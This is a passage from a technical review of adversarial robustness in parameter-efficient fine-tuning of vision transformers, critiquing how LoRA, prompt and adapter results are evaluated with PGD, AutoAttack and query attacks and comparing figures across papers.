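For shallow prompts with plain adversarial training, including the prompts in the attack lowers accuracy by 86 points.

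Eskandar and colleagues call the attack with prompts "adaptive", which in robustness research usually means redesigned to get around a particular defence. Their attack, however, is ordinary white-box PGD on the deployed model. It maximises the prompted model's cross-entropy within the budget and requires no special insight into prompts.

They also describe the problem as gradient obfuscation, another name for gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead an attacker, but that doesn't fit well either. The misleading gradients came from a different network. The deployed model's own gradients are useful to an attacker, since ten steps along them bring accuracy down to about 1%.

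The baselines' failure therefore suggests that the attack used in training was faulty. Eskandar and colleagues suspect that it computed perturbations from the frozen ViT, without the prompts. They offer this only as a hypothesis, which is odd because their own training code would settle it. They are almost certainly right, because a training attack that included the prompts would have been nearly the same as the attack that later reduced accuracy to 1%, and the training loss would have been enormous throughout.

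Prompts themselves can learn some robustness with the plain loss, as Hua and colleagues showed with attacks on the complete model.

### Warning signs

The first sign is in the table, where FGSM does more damage than PGD in all four rows, although it takes only one step. Extra steps should push the loss higher when the gradients come from the model being attacked, but they can be wasted when the gradients come from a different model, because the later steps exploit details of that model. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Downstream Transfer Attack* that strong transfer attacks, which use one model's gradients to fool another, tend to overfit the source model and then transfer poorly.

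High clean accuracy is another sign that the robustness may not be real. The deep-prompt baseline with plain adversarial training kept 94.84% accuracy on clean images, whereas full adversarial fine-tuning in the same experiments lowered it to 82.42%. A module that seems to reach 90% robust accuracy while losing almost no clean accuracy is worth checking again.

An attack that needs no gradients can test the suspicion directly. RayS repeatedly queries the deployed model and uses only the labels it returns, so nobody can run it on the wrong gradients by accident. Eskandar and colleagues ran it on their deep-prompt models, along with AdaEA, which builds perturbations on an ensemble of other models and transfers them. The table also lists PGD-10 with the prompts included:

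| Training loss | PGD-10 (%) | RayS (%) | AdaEA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 3.04 | 5.06 | 66.55 |
| TRADES | 3.17 | 11.71 | 66.27 |
| ADAPT with cross-entropy | 38.27 | 43.05 | 58.21 |
| ADAPT with KL divergence | 40.21 | 40.09 | 52.06 |

RayS, which uses only the model's predicted labels, cuts the plain baseline's accuracy to 5.06%, while PGD without the prompts leaves it at 90.30%. An attack that supposedly uses every weight should do at least as well as one that uses only labels, so this gap means something is wrong with the white-box attack.

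Under AdaEA, a transfer attack, the two baselines with almost no robustness score highest, ahead of both ADAPT models. These baselines were trained on perturbations from an ordinary ViT, and AdaEA's perturbations also come from ordinary models, so the test is close to the attack they were trained on. Testing with a transfer attack alone can therefore lead someone to pick the worst model.

### PGD-10 on the right model

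An attack that includes the modules is valid but may still be weak. The results for ADAPT with KL divergence hint at this, since RayS, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy slightly more than PGD-10 did.

AutoAttack makes a much larger difference. Eskandar and colleagues tested each deep-prompt model with PGD-10, with a version of PGD that uses the CW loss (built from score differences), and with AutoAttack, all with the prompts in place. These are the results for ADAPT with cross-entropy and for MART, one of the older losses they used as a baseline:

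| Dataset | Training loss | PGD-10 (%) | CW (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ADAPT | 38.27 | 35.94 | 19.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 12.10 | 9.62 | 15.25 |
| Imagenette | ADAPT | 31.34 | 28.25 | 13.81 |
| Imagenette | MART | 17.35 | 14.03 | 19.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | ADAPT | 22.15 | 19.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 6.59 | 4.99 | 8.50 |

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack removes almost half of ADAPT's robust accuracy, leaving 19.90%. The paper's abstract reports roughly 40%, measured with PGD-10, but the AutoAttack figure is the better estimate of the model's robustness.

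ADAPT's 18.4-point drop under AutoAttack is unusually large. Yuan and colleagues' LoRA model lost less than five points between PGD-20 and AutoAttack. The prompts are probably not the reason, because Eskandar and colleagues' fully fine-tuned models also lost about 18 points. Changing the loss to CW accounts for only 2.3 points of ADAPT's drop. The rest could come from AutoAttack's additional steps and targeted attacks, or from some difference in how Eskandar and colleagues ran it.

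The MART rows suggest that the attacks were run with different settings. AutoAttack runs many more steps than the other two attacks, so MART's accuracy should be lower under AutoAttack than under CW, but it is higher on all three datasets. Eskandar and colleagues don't explain this. AutoAttack may have had a different budget or different input scaling. Running PGD with 100 steps and several random starts would help to separate the explanations. A fall in ADAPT's accuracy from 38% towards 20% would mean that PGD-10 was too weak, but if the accuracy barely moved, the AutoAttack settings would need checking first.

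The safest figure for each model is its lowest accuracy under any attack. On CIFAR-100, MART scores higher than ADAPT under AutoAttack, 8.50% to 7.92%, but CW reduces MART to 4.99%. Combining all the attacks image by image, as AutoAttack does with its own four, is better still. The combined accuracy can be lower than under any single attack because different attacks fool the model on different images.

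### An attacker who has only the public backbone

Attacking the backbone alone is a valid but narrower test, which measures robustness to attackers who can't access the modules. Many deployed models start from a backbone that anyone can download, while the modules stay on the owner's server. An attacker can then compute gradients on the backbone and hope that the perturbations transfer to the full model.

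Attacks built using only the public backbone often fool fine-tuned models that had no adversarial training. Zheng and colleagues attacked ViT-Bs fine-tuned on ten datasets in this way, with a perturbation budget of 10/255. They searched for the layers whose features were easiest to disturb, then altered the image to make the token directions in those layers as different as possible from those of the clean image. The fine-tuned models misclassified 95.2% of the attacked images with LoRA, 95.3% with AdaptFormer (a type of adapter) and 93.1% with full fine-tuning. These error rates include images that the models would have misclassified without the attack.

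Starting from a robust backbone helps a lot, but LoRA models remain easier to attack than fully fine-tuned ones. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned an adversarially pretrained XCiT, another kind of vision transformer, error rates fell below 30% with full fine-tuning and below 45% with LoRA. Their own attack did almost ten points more damage to the LoRA models. They attribute this weakness of small modules to the frozen weights, which keep the features close to those of the backbone the attacker has.

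The opposite result, a model that survives a backbone-only attack, says very little. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, fine-tuned three public backbones in the ordinary way, with no adversarial training at all, and attacked them using the original backbones. DINOv2, MAE and MSN are ViTs pretrained on images without labels. The table gives accuracy on Imagenette under an attack on the original model's class scores:

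| Backbone | LoRA (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 5.0 | 92.0 |
| MAE | 6.1 | 77.1 |
| MSN | 6.0 | 75.7 |

A white-box attack would almost certainly bring the fully fine-tuned models' scores close to zero as well. They scored high only because ordinary fine-tuning had moved their weights far enough that these perturbations did not work on them.

Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, found full fine-tuning nearly as vulnerable as LoRA. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the size of the attacks. The Geneva group behind the table held the average distortion to a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, which is a root-mean-square change of 1% of the pixel range, or about 2.6/255. A perturbation that uses the full budget of 10/255 on every pixel is almost four times as large.

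Training on perturbations generated from the backbone also produces inflated robustness figures. In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models on their own attack, and a model that started from a standard supervised backbone scored 90.5% on clean images and 87.75% under the same attack at 10/255. They describe this as universal robustness, but both attacks in the comparison were generated from the backbone.

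Robustness to one attack may not extend to another. A model trained against PAP, an attack that adds one fixed pattern to every image, kept 97.89% accuracy under PAP but only 26.25% under Zheng and colleagues' attack. The gap was about as large with a DINO backbone. With MAE it disappeared, perhaps because both attacks work mainly on MAE's early layers and produce similar perturbations.

### Tokens that have to stay secret

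Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, turn the attacker's ignorance of the modules into the defence itself. They add ten trainable tokens to the input of a frozen backbone, much like shallow prompts, and assume that the owner keeps them private. The tokens $r$ maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\cos\big(f([r, x]), f(x)\big) + \cos\big(f([r, x_{\text{adv}}]), f(x)\big)\Big], \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = A(f, x)$$

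where $f$ is the backbone, $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between two sets of features and $A$ is the attack. The first term keeps the features of clean images as they were. The second pulls the features of attacked images back to those of the clean originals. No labels are necessary, so one set of tokens can serve several tasks.

The attack $A(f, x)$ doesn't depend on the tokens $r$, so they are trained against perturbations made for a network without them. The same is true of the failing prompt baselines, though here it is a deliberate choice.

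On ImageNet, the protected models do well against such perturbations and lose little clean accuracy. The table gives results for three sizes of DINOv2, in per cent. AutoAttack, like PGD, ran on the original model:

| Model | Clean, without tokens | Clean, with tokens | PGD, without tokens | PGD, with tokens | AutoAttack, with tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80.0 | 78.5 | 0.0 | 31.9 | 29.5 |
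| Base | 83.4 | 83.1 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 46.4 |
| Large | 85.5 | 84.2 | 0.3 | 62.9 | 60.1 |

Pulfer and colleagues call all these attacks white-box because the attacker knows the architecture, the backbone's weights and the training data. By the usual definition they are transfer attacks, because the attacker can't compute gradients through the model that makes the predictions. The PGD perturbations are also fairly small, with the same 40-decibel limit on distortion.

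Pulfer and colleagues never tested an attacker who knows the tokens, so there is no experimental evidence that any of this robustness holds in that case. Little of it would probably survive, because Eskandar and colleagues' shallow prompts were also trained on perturbations computed without them and failed once the attack included them. Even when the training attacks included the prompts, shallow prompts gave a standard ViT-B little robustness on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset than ImageNet.

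Everything in the last two columns therefore depends on secrecy, which may be a weak protection here. Training converges in under 200 steps with batches of eight images, which Pulfer and colleagues count as about 6,200 gradient computations, and their code is public. They acknowledge that an attacker might train similar tokens and use them to build a better attack. These substitutes would only need to give gradients similar to those of the real tokens, not have the same values.

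Pulfer and colleagues reply that the attacker would have to guess how many tokens the owner uses and in which layers. Nobody has measured how much this uncertainty protects the model. One could train several sets of tokens from different random starts, build an attack from gradients averaged over all but one set, and measure the accuracy of a model that uses the remaining set under that attack.

Secret tokens also give no obvious protection against attacks that only query the model. RayS and Square Attack need only the model's outputs, which anyone who can use the protected model can collect. The AutoAttack column doesn't cover this case, because its Square Attack queried the original model instead of the protected one.

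Private tokens could still be useful against an attacker who only reuses perturbations made for the public backbone. They take little compute to train and barely affect clean accuracy. But they can't replace adversarial training on the complete model, and their scores should be reported separately from white-box results.

### A checklist

1. **Attack the model that users will run.** It should include the modules, the trained head and the input normalisation. With plain LoRA, merge the matrices into the backbone first, so that there is no version without them to attack by mistake.
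2. **Check the connection.** On a few clean images, the attack code and the deployed model should give identical scores. Changing a module's weights should then change the gradient at the pixels.
3. **Try two extreme budgets.** At an epsilon of 0, accuracy should equal clean accuracy. At 128/255 an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so a working attack should push accuracy down to chance or below.
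4. **Compare FGSM, PGD-10 and PGD-100.** More steps should not make the model look more robust. If accuracy is still falling at 100 steps, use more steps or several random starts.
5. **Run AutoAttack on the complete model.** State the epsilon and the number of test images. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the sampling error is about 1.6 points.
6. **Run a query attack separately.** If RayS or Square Attack does more damage than PGD, look for a fault in the gradients before trusting any result.
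7. **Combine the attacks image by image.** Count an image as robust only if the model withstands all of them.
8. **Label backbone-only results as transfer attacks.** Report them beside the white-box figure, and say which parts of the model the attacker doesn't know.

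## How close the results come to full adversarial fine-tuning

With a standard ViT-B on CIFAR-10, LoRA and its variants keep about 93% to 98% of the robust accuracy that full adversarial fine-tuning reaches under AutoAttack. Prompts keep a little over half. On harder datasets LoRA usually keeps less, and in one experiment it kept only a third.

Each of these percentages compares a small module with full fine-tuning in the same paper, because full fine-tuning results vary too much between papers.

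### Why results from different papers don't mix

Full fine-tuning of a ViT-B on CIFAR-10 scores 48.26% under AutoAttack in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, 41.16% in Wang and colleagues' and 34.77% in Eskandar and colleagues'. This 13.5-point spread is much larger than the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, which is only about three points in both papers that test LoRA. FullLoRA's 46.97% is 1.3 points below full fine-tuning in its own paper, but comparing it with Wang and colleagues' 41.16% would make it look almost six points better.

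Small choices in the training recipe can change the baseline. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, a fully trained ViT-B reached 48.33% with gradient clipping and stayed at chance level (10%) without it. Switching from AdamW with a cyclic learning rate to SGD with sudden learning-rate cuts raised the score from 46.16% to 49.06%, about as much as the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

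Lv and colleagues got 48.55%, so three groups have now got close to 48% with similar recipes. The other two baselines therefore look weak, which makes it easier for a small module to seem close to them. Wang and colleagues don't list gradient clipping or data augmentation in their training details. If they left out augmentation, robust overfitting could account for some of the seven-point gap.

Full fine-tuning of a ViT-B is also a modest target. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, lists a large convolutional network that reaches 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Its training used 300 million extra synthetic images.

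In the tables below, "share" means the small module's AutoAttack accuracy divided by that of full fine-tuning in the same paper. The share depends on the attack budget, epsilon. As epsilon shrinks towards zero, the share approaches the ratio of the two clean accuracies, which is usually close to 100%.

### LoRA and FullLoRA

Yuan and colleagues have the widest set of comparisons. All of these use a standard ViT-B, and each pair of figures gives clean accuracy and then AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent:

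| Dataset | All weights | LoRA | LoRA share | FullLoRA | FullLoRA share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.83 / 48.26 | 84.11 / 45.13 | 93.5 | 87.16 / 46.97 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.02 / 27.49 | 63.91 / 22.53 | 82.0 | 61.23 / 25.80 | 93.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 44.79 / 22.07 | 45.12 / 18.42 | 83.5 | 45.25 / 20.80 | 94.2 |
| Imagenette | 93.40 / 67.60 | 94.00 / 60.00 | 88.8 | 93.48 / 64.02 | 94.7 |
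| ImageNet | 73.82 / 47.39 | 73.84 / 42.32 | 89.3 | 73.98 / 45.17 | 95.3 |

FullLoRA's robust accuracy is 1.3 to 3.6 points below that of full fine-tuning across the five datasets, but its clean accuracy is equal or higher on all of them. Plain LoRA trails full fine-tuning by 3.1 to 7.6 points in robust accuracy. Both methods reach the largest share of full fine-tuning's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the dataset that most papers rely on. On ImageNet, FullLoRA took 153 hours on four GPUs, compared with 207 for full fine-tuning.

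The share of full fine-tuning's accuracy that each method keeps hardly depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues also ran ZOO, which uses no gradients, and BPDA, which targets models with misleading gradients. FullLoRA kept 97% of full fine-tuning's accuracy under ZOO and 96% under BPDA, while LoRA kept 93% and 92%. ZOO did less damage than PGD to every adversarially trained model, as expected when gradients are not misleading.

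The shares also change little when LoRA, FullLoRA and full fine-tuning all use a different adversarial training method. With MART, LoRA's share on CIFAR-10 is 93.9% and FullLoRA's is 97.2%. The shares are nearly the same with PRM, which removes the perturbation from randomly chosen patches during training. With AGAT, which drops some tokens to save time, they fall slightly, to 92.6% and 95.7%.

The Imagenette figures are less precise than the rest because Yuan and colleagues tested on only 500 images. FullLoRA's deficit of 3.6 points amounts to 18 images. An average over five runs on 500 images also has to be a multiple of 0.04, and the reported 64.02 isn't, so either the test set or the averaging must differ from the description.

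Wang and colleagues reran LoRA and LNLoRA next to SAFT, their method of training scattered weights in the backbone itself. The figures again give clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy for a ViT-B, with the share in brackets:

| Dataset | All weights | LoRA | LNLoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.04 / 41.16 | 79.51 / 38.63 (93.9) | 79.59 / 39.07 (94.9) | 82.55 / 41.61 (101.1) |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.14 / 22.58 | 60.78 / 19.76 (87.5) | 61.05 / 19.80 (87.7) | 62.60 / 21.80 (96.5) |
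| TinyImageNet | 58.82 / 14.92 | 55.53 / 4.89 (32.8) | 56.03 / 5.73 (38.4) | 54.40 / 14.34 (96.1) |

On CIFAR-10, LoRA kept nearly the same share of full fine-tuning's score in the two papers, 93.5% and 93.9%, although their raw scores are more than six points apart. Lv and colleagues found a somewhat higher share, 97.3%, with the plain adversarial loss. With TRADES and DKL, their LoRA modules beat full fine-tuning by about one point, but in the other rerun LoRA with TRADES kept only 91.8%.

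Changing the backbone makes more difference. These are the shares on CIFAR-10 for three kinds of model, in per cent:

| Model | LoRA, Yuan and colleagues | FullLoRA, Yuan and colleagues | LoRA, Wang and colleagues | LNLoRA, Wang and colleagues | SAFT, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 93.5 | 97.3 | 93.9 | 94.9 | 101.1 |
| ViT-S | 89.5 | 97.3 | 86.3 | 87.2 | 94.9 |
| Swin-B | 92.5 | 94.9 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 92.4 |

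The ViT-S rows cover two different networks, one with 47.3 million weights (Yuan and colleagues) and one with 21.4 million (Wang and colleagues). The Swin-B models also differ before adversarial training, with clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 97.88% in one paper and 87.26% in the other. A small module may have more to correct if the backbone handles CIFAR-10's small images poorly to begin with.

### The budget behind the ImageNet figures

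Yuan and colleagues give a single attack budget, 8/255, for all their datasets. This is hard to believe for ImageNet, because Rebuffi and colleagues call 4/255 the most common choice for ImageNet models, and ImageNet, with its thousand classes, is harder to defend than the other datasets.

Swin-B, trained with the recipe in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, scored 74.36% on clean ImageNet images and 38.61% under AutoAttack, almost certainly at 4/255. The fully fine-tuned ViT-B of Yuan and colleagues has about the same clean accuracy. For its reported robustness to be correct, it would have to be nine points more robust than Swin-B against a perturbation budget twice as large.

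Doubling the perturbation budget normally lowers robust accuracy a lot. On Stanford Dogs, Zhao and Bagchi's fully fine-tuned Swin-B lost about 15 points when the budget rose from 4/255 to 8/255. At 4/255, however, 47.39% on ImageNet would be unremarkable, since a ViT-B that Rebuffi and colleagues trained adversarially from scratch reached 54.15% at that budget under a set of attacks that included AutoAttack.

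The most likely explanation is that the ImageNet runs used 4/255, or that the code applied the 8/255 after normalising the images, which would make the real budget even smaller. The paper presumably used the same attack on all three ImageNet models, so FullLoRA's lead over LoRA still holds. But a smaller budget raises every share, so the 95.3% is weak evidence that FullLoRA would stay this close to full fine-tuning on ImageNet at a true 8/255.

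### Prompts

Eskandar and colleagues compared deep prompts and a trained patch embedding, about 1% of the weights, with full fine-tuning. Each group of figures gives clean accuracy, PGD-10 accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent. The prompts use ADAPT with cross-entropy throughout:

| Dataset and loss for full fine-tuning | All weights | Prompts | PGD-10 share | AutoAttack share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
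| CIFAR-10, plain | 82.42 / 53.41 / 34.77 | 79.05 / 38.27 / 19.90 | 71.7 | 57.2 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.02 / 54.19 / 36.48 | 79.05 / 38.27 / 19.90 | 70.6 | 54.6 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 65.5 / 32.89 / 9.99 | 60.2 / 22.15 / 7.92 | 67.3 | 79.3 |
| Imagenette, TRADES | 82.4 / 53.4 / 16.33 | 59.95 / 31.34 / 13.81 | 58.7 | 84.6 |

The AutoAttack shares on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette are high because the full fine-tuning baseline scored so low. It reached only 16.33% on Imagenette here, whereas Lv and colleagues got 61.81% with the same type of loss and model. Prompts trained with MART beat that baseline on Imagenette under AutoAttack, with 19.36%, but classified only 44.2% of clean images correctly. These AutoAttack comparisons are therefore a poor guide to how close prompts come to full fine-tuning.

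RayS, the attack that uses only predicted labels, avoids whatever went wrong with AutoAttack. Under RayS, the prompted CIFAR-10 model had 43.05% accuracy, or 76% of the TRADES model's 56.78%. Depending on the attack, prompts keep between 55% and 76% of full fine-tuning's robustness on CIFAR-10. Hua and colleagues' deep prompts kept 62% of full fine-tuning's robustness under PGD-10, on a standard ViT-B with a frozen patch embedding.

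Larger backbones narrow the gap a little. Under PGD, the prompts reach 66% of the TRADES accuracy with ViT-S, 71% with ViT-B and 72% with ViT-L, and the drop in clean accuracy shrinks from 7.4 points to 5.0 and 3.1. But Eskandar and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only one of the three sizes. They also never fully fine-tuned a model with the ADAPT loss, so none of these comparisons separates the effect of the prompts from that of the loss.

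### Bottleneck adapters

Few results exist for bottleneck adapters in a standard backbone, and most fall well short of full adversarial fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, Hua and colleagues' adapters reached 58% of full fine-tuning's PGD-10 accuracy with a ViT-B and 63% with a Swin-B. On Caltech256, they reached 42% and 30%, respectively. The best learning rate for adapters on CIFAR-10 was the highest one tested, so a higher rate might have raised these percentages.

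UniPELT, which combines adapters with LoRA and prefixes, is the nearest thing to a second test. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, it trained 11.42 million parameters and kept 92.5% on CIFAR-10, 80.3% on CIFAR-100 and 77.2% on TinyImageNet. It was less robust on all three than plain LoRA, which has fewer than half as many parameters. The adapters and prefixes seem to have added no robustness, although UniPELT's learning rate was a tenth of LoRA's.

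When the backbone was already robust, adapters beat full fine-tuning on several of the datasets that Zhao and Bagchi tested, so an adapter can support a robust classifier. Testing whether an adapter can make a standard backbone robust would require a proper learning-rate search and evaluation with AutoAttack, and no published comparison has both.

### "Comparable" and "competitive"

In their abstract, Yuan and colleagues call FullLoRA's robustness "comparable" to that of full fine-tuning. That is fair if losing 3% to 6% of full fine-tuning's robust accuracy is acceptable. In the text, they report a loss of 1 to 2 points on CIFAR-10, which matches their tables for PGD and AutoAttack. The two methods tie under CW-20. Plain LoRA's robustness is not comparable, since it loses almost a fifth of the robust accuracy on CIFAR-100.

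Under PGD-10, the best prompts from Eskandar and colleagues have robust accuracy 13 to 14 points below that of full fine-tuning. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, their robust accuracy is more than 40% lower in relative terms. The tables therefore don't support the paper's description of roughly 40% robust accuracy, measured with PGD-10, as "competitive" with full fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues write that SAFT "approaches or surpasses" full adversarial training. Across their three models and three datasets with the plain loss, it surpasses full training under AutoAttack only with ViT-B on CIFAR-10, by 0.45 points, against a weak baseline. It approaches full training in most of the other cases. With MART, SAFT kept 90.5%. They also report a remaining gap of about one point for ViT-S and Swin-B, but under AutoAttack the gaps are 2.1 and 2.7 points, respectively.

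A summary score can also hide a loss. Lv and colleagues add up each method's differences from full fine-tuning on clean accuracy, PGD-20, CW-20 and AutoAttack. FullLoRA's total is +0.03 because small gains on the first three offset a loss of 1.41 points under AutoAttack, the only thorough test of the four.

### Does FullLoRA really beat LoRA?

FullLoRA beats LoRA by 1.8 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 in its own paper, but LNLoRA leads by 0.4 points in the rerun by Wang and colleagues.

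Much of this disagreement may come from comparing different configurations. FullLoRA adds the trainable normalisation and also adapts the patch embedding and the head. In the ablation by Yuan and colleagues, those extra placements account for 1.1 points of the gain and the normalisation for only 0.7. Wang and colleagues call their baseline LNLoRA, which is the name of the module alone, and don't say where they inserted it. If they kept LoRA's usual positions, their 0.4 points should be compared with the 0.7, and the difference is too small to matter.

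The evidence from CIFAR-100 is less convincing. FullLoRA leads LoRA by 3.3 points in one paper, and LNLoRA leads it by 0.04 points in the other. No ablation shows how much of the 3.3-point lead comes from normalisation and how much from placement.

Other results count against the normalisation. When Wang and colleagues trained with TRADES or MART, LNLoRA was 0.6 to 0.7 points less robust than LoRA. Lv and colleagues tested the method under its full name, FullLoRA, at rank 16, and it beat LoRA by 2.3 points under PGD-20 but was 0.1 points behind under AutoAttack. So no other group has found a clear advantage for the normalised modules under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and someone who wants a mergeable module has little reason to choose them over plain LoRA.

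### LoRA on TinyImageNet

The results differ most on TinyImageNet, where LoRA's share is 83.5% in one paper and 32.8% in the other. Both groups used rank 32 and a ViT-B with standard pretraining on ImageNet.

Wang and colleagues blame the low rank, arguing that low-rank updates become inadequate as the new task moves further from the pretraining data. But TinyImageNet consists of shrunken ImageNet photographs, so it should be closer to the pretraining data than CIFAR-10 is. The LoRA modules that performed better in the other paper also had the same rank and nearly the same number of parameters.

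Image size looks like a better candidate at first. Wang and colleagues used images of 64 × 64 pixels with patches of 8 × 8, which gives 64 patches. Yuan and colleagues give a width of 224 pixels for TinyImageNet, which would normally mean 196 patches. Their training times tell against this, however. Dividing the processor time for full fine-tuning by the number of training images gives:

| Dataset | Seconds per training image, whole run |
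|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.83 |
| Imagenette | 2.4 |
| ImageNet | 2.3 |

TinyImageNet took as long per image as CIFAR-10, where the network has 65 tokens, and about a third as long as the two datasets with large images. The reported parameter count of 85.37 million also suggests that the network didn't use 224-pixel images with 16 × 16 patches, because a ViT-B with that setup and 200 classes has 85.95 million weights. Both groups therefore probably used about the same number of tokens per image, so image size explains little of their disagreement on TinyImageNet. It can't explain the disagreements on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 either, because both groups appear to have used 32-pixel images with 4 × 4 patches.

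Random variation is far too small to explain the 13-point difference on TinyImageNet. Yuan and colleagues ran FullLoRA five times, and the standard deviation under AutoAttack was 0.09 points on both CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The true spread may be somewhat larger, since the run in their CIFAR-10 ablation scored 49.76% under CW-20, five standard deviations below their five-run average.

Random seeds matter for the smaller gaps, and Wang and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs. The choice of test images adds error that repeating the training doesn't remove. If exactly one of two models is right on 10% of 10,000 test images, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.3 points. Chance could therefore produce gaps as large as SAFT's 0.45-point lead over full fine-tuning and LNLoRA's 0.44-point lead over LoRA.

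The remaining possible explanation is the learning rate, which Wang and colleagues set 125 times lower for LoRA than Yuan and colleagues did. Slow training would explain why LoRA ended up below full fine-tuning on both clean and robust accuracy in the runs with the lower rate. It isn't a complete explanation, though, because LoRA kept 94% on CIFAR-10 at the same low rate. TinyImageNet has twice as many training images, so at the same batch size LoRA would have had twice as many updates to catch up.

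Until someone repeats the TinyImageNet experiment at a higher learning rate, it is safer to treat the 33% share as a failed run than as a limit of LoRA.

### Gains and losses in clean accuracy

The papers disagree even on the direction in which small modules move clean accuracy. This table gives LoRA's clean accuracy minus that of full fine-tuning, in points:

| Dataset | Yuan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Lv and colleagues |
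|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +1.28 | −5.53 | +0.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | +2.89 | −3.36 | – |
| TinyImageNet | +0.33 | −3.29 | – |

The gains may arise because the frozen weights preserve what the backbone learned from ordinary images, and the small module disturbs less of it. Wang and colleagues explain their losses with SAFT the opposite way, suggesting that frozen weights leave less freedom to fit clean images. Both explanations are plausible, and we can't use their LoRA runs to choose between them if the learning rate was too low.

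Lv and colleagues' result is compatible with the learning-rate explanation but doesn't confirm it. They used the same learning rate, 0.1, for LoRA and full fine-tuning, and LoRA lost no clean accuracy. However, they multiply the LoRA product by a constant $\alpha$ whose value they don't give. In the first step of gradient descent, this constant multiplies the change to the weights by $\alpha^2$. With $\alpha = 7$, a rate of 0.1 would act like a rate of about 5.

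### Robustness on shifted test images

All the shares so far come from test images that resemble the training images. Wang and colleagues also attacked their CIFAR-10 models on other images, and there full fine-tuning lost its lead. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set that other researchers collected in the same way as the original. CINIC-10 supplies ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes, and CIFAR-10-C adds defects such as noise and blur, here at the highest severity. All figures are accuracies in per cent:

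| Test images | All weights, no attack | LoRA, no attack | SAFT, no attack | All weights, PGD-20 | LoRA, PGD-20 | SAFT, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.04 | 79.51 | 82.55 | 43.60 | 41.58 | 44.41 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 72.80 | 66.50 | 70.00 | 25.05 | 27.10 | 28.20 |
| CINIC-10, ImageNet part | 60.62 | 56.77 | 59.05 | 22.54 | 23.32 | 24.30 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 69.58 | 65.50 | 68.29 | 25.21 | 26.79 | 27.86 |

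LoRA's accuracy under attack is two points lower than full fine-tuning's on the original test set and two points higher on CIFAR-10.1. Its accuracy without an attack is four to six points lower on every test set. The fully fine-tuned model may have overfitted to attacks on its training images, which would reduce its robustness most on unfamiliar images.

If so, the advantage might disappear against a stronger baseline such as the 48% models. The advantage also depends on the LoRA run having worked. On corrupted TinyImageNet images, accuracy under PGD-20 was 0.88% with LoRA and 2.57% with full fine-tuning. Nobody has repeated these tests with AutoAttack.

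## Adapting the image encoder of CLIP

The classifiers compared so far have a fixed list of classes and a head with one row of weights for each. CLIP takes its classes as text, in short descriptions such as "a photo of a cat". If $z(x)$ is the vector that its image encoder, here a ViT-B, computes for an image and $t_k$ the vector that its text encoder computes for the $k$-th description, the probability of class $k$ is

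$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(z(x), t_k)/T)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(z(x), t_j)/T)}$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity and $T$ a constant. Adversarial training works as before, with these probabilities in the cross-entropy. The text vectors act as a ready-made head for any list of classes, so a defence also has to hold for classes that no fine-tuning run has covered.

Adversarial training on a few classes gives little reason to expect robustness on unseen ones. The loss depends mainly on how an attack moves the image vector relative to the text vectors of the training classes. With ten classes, the differences between those text vectors span at most nine dimensions of the 512-dimensional space that images and text share in a CLIP ViT-B. An attack could move the image vector a long way in the other directions with little effect on the training loss, and the text vector of an unseen class may well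 point along one of them.

### TeCoA and joint prompts

Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA (text-image contrastive adversarial training) in 2022. It trains on attacked images with the cross-entropy above and keeps the text descriptions fixed. The earlier R-Adapt comparisons included the fully fine-tuned TeCoA encoder, but the same loss can also train prompts in a frozen image encoder. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, by Zhou, Xia and colleagues, describes these prompts as sitting between the class token and the patch tokens, with the training attack computed with the prompts in place. The 200 prompts are trained on the whole of ImageNet. A ViT-B with patches of 32 × 32 pixels (ViT-B/32) normally processes 50 tokens, so 200 prompts would make its sequence five times as long.

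Zhou and colleagues presented their own method, FAP, at NeurIPS 2024. It needs only 16 images per class, about 1% of ImageNet, and trains deep prompts in both encoders. The text prompts are a linear projection of the image prompts, so the two sets change together. The loss is close to TRADES:

$$C(x) + \lambda\,\big(1 + \cos(z(x'), z(x))\big)\,D$$

$C(x)$ is again the cross-entropy on the clean image $x$, and $D$ is the divergence between the predictions for $x$ and its attacked version $x'$. The new factor in the middle shrinks as the clean and attacked image vectors move apart, so the loss is lower when different vectors lead to the same prediction. Zhou and colleagues argue that without this factor, training ends up with tiny perturbations from which the model learns little.

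It is odd to reward moving the two vectors apart, because if they pointed in opposite directions, the factor would be zero and the penalty on $D$ would vanish. The vectors can also move apart in directions that the training classes hardly measure, which might hurt performance on other classes.

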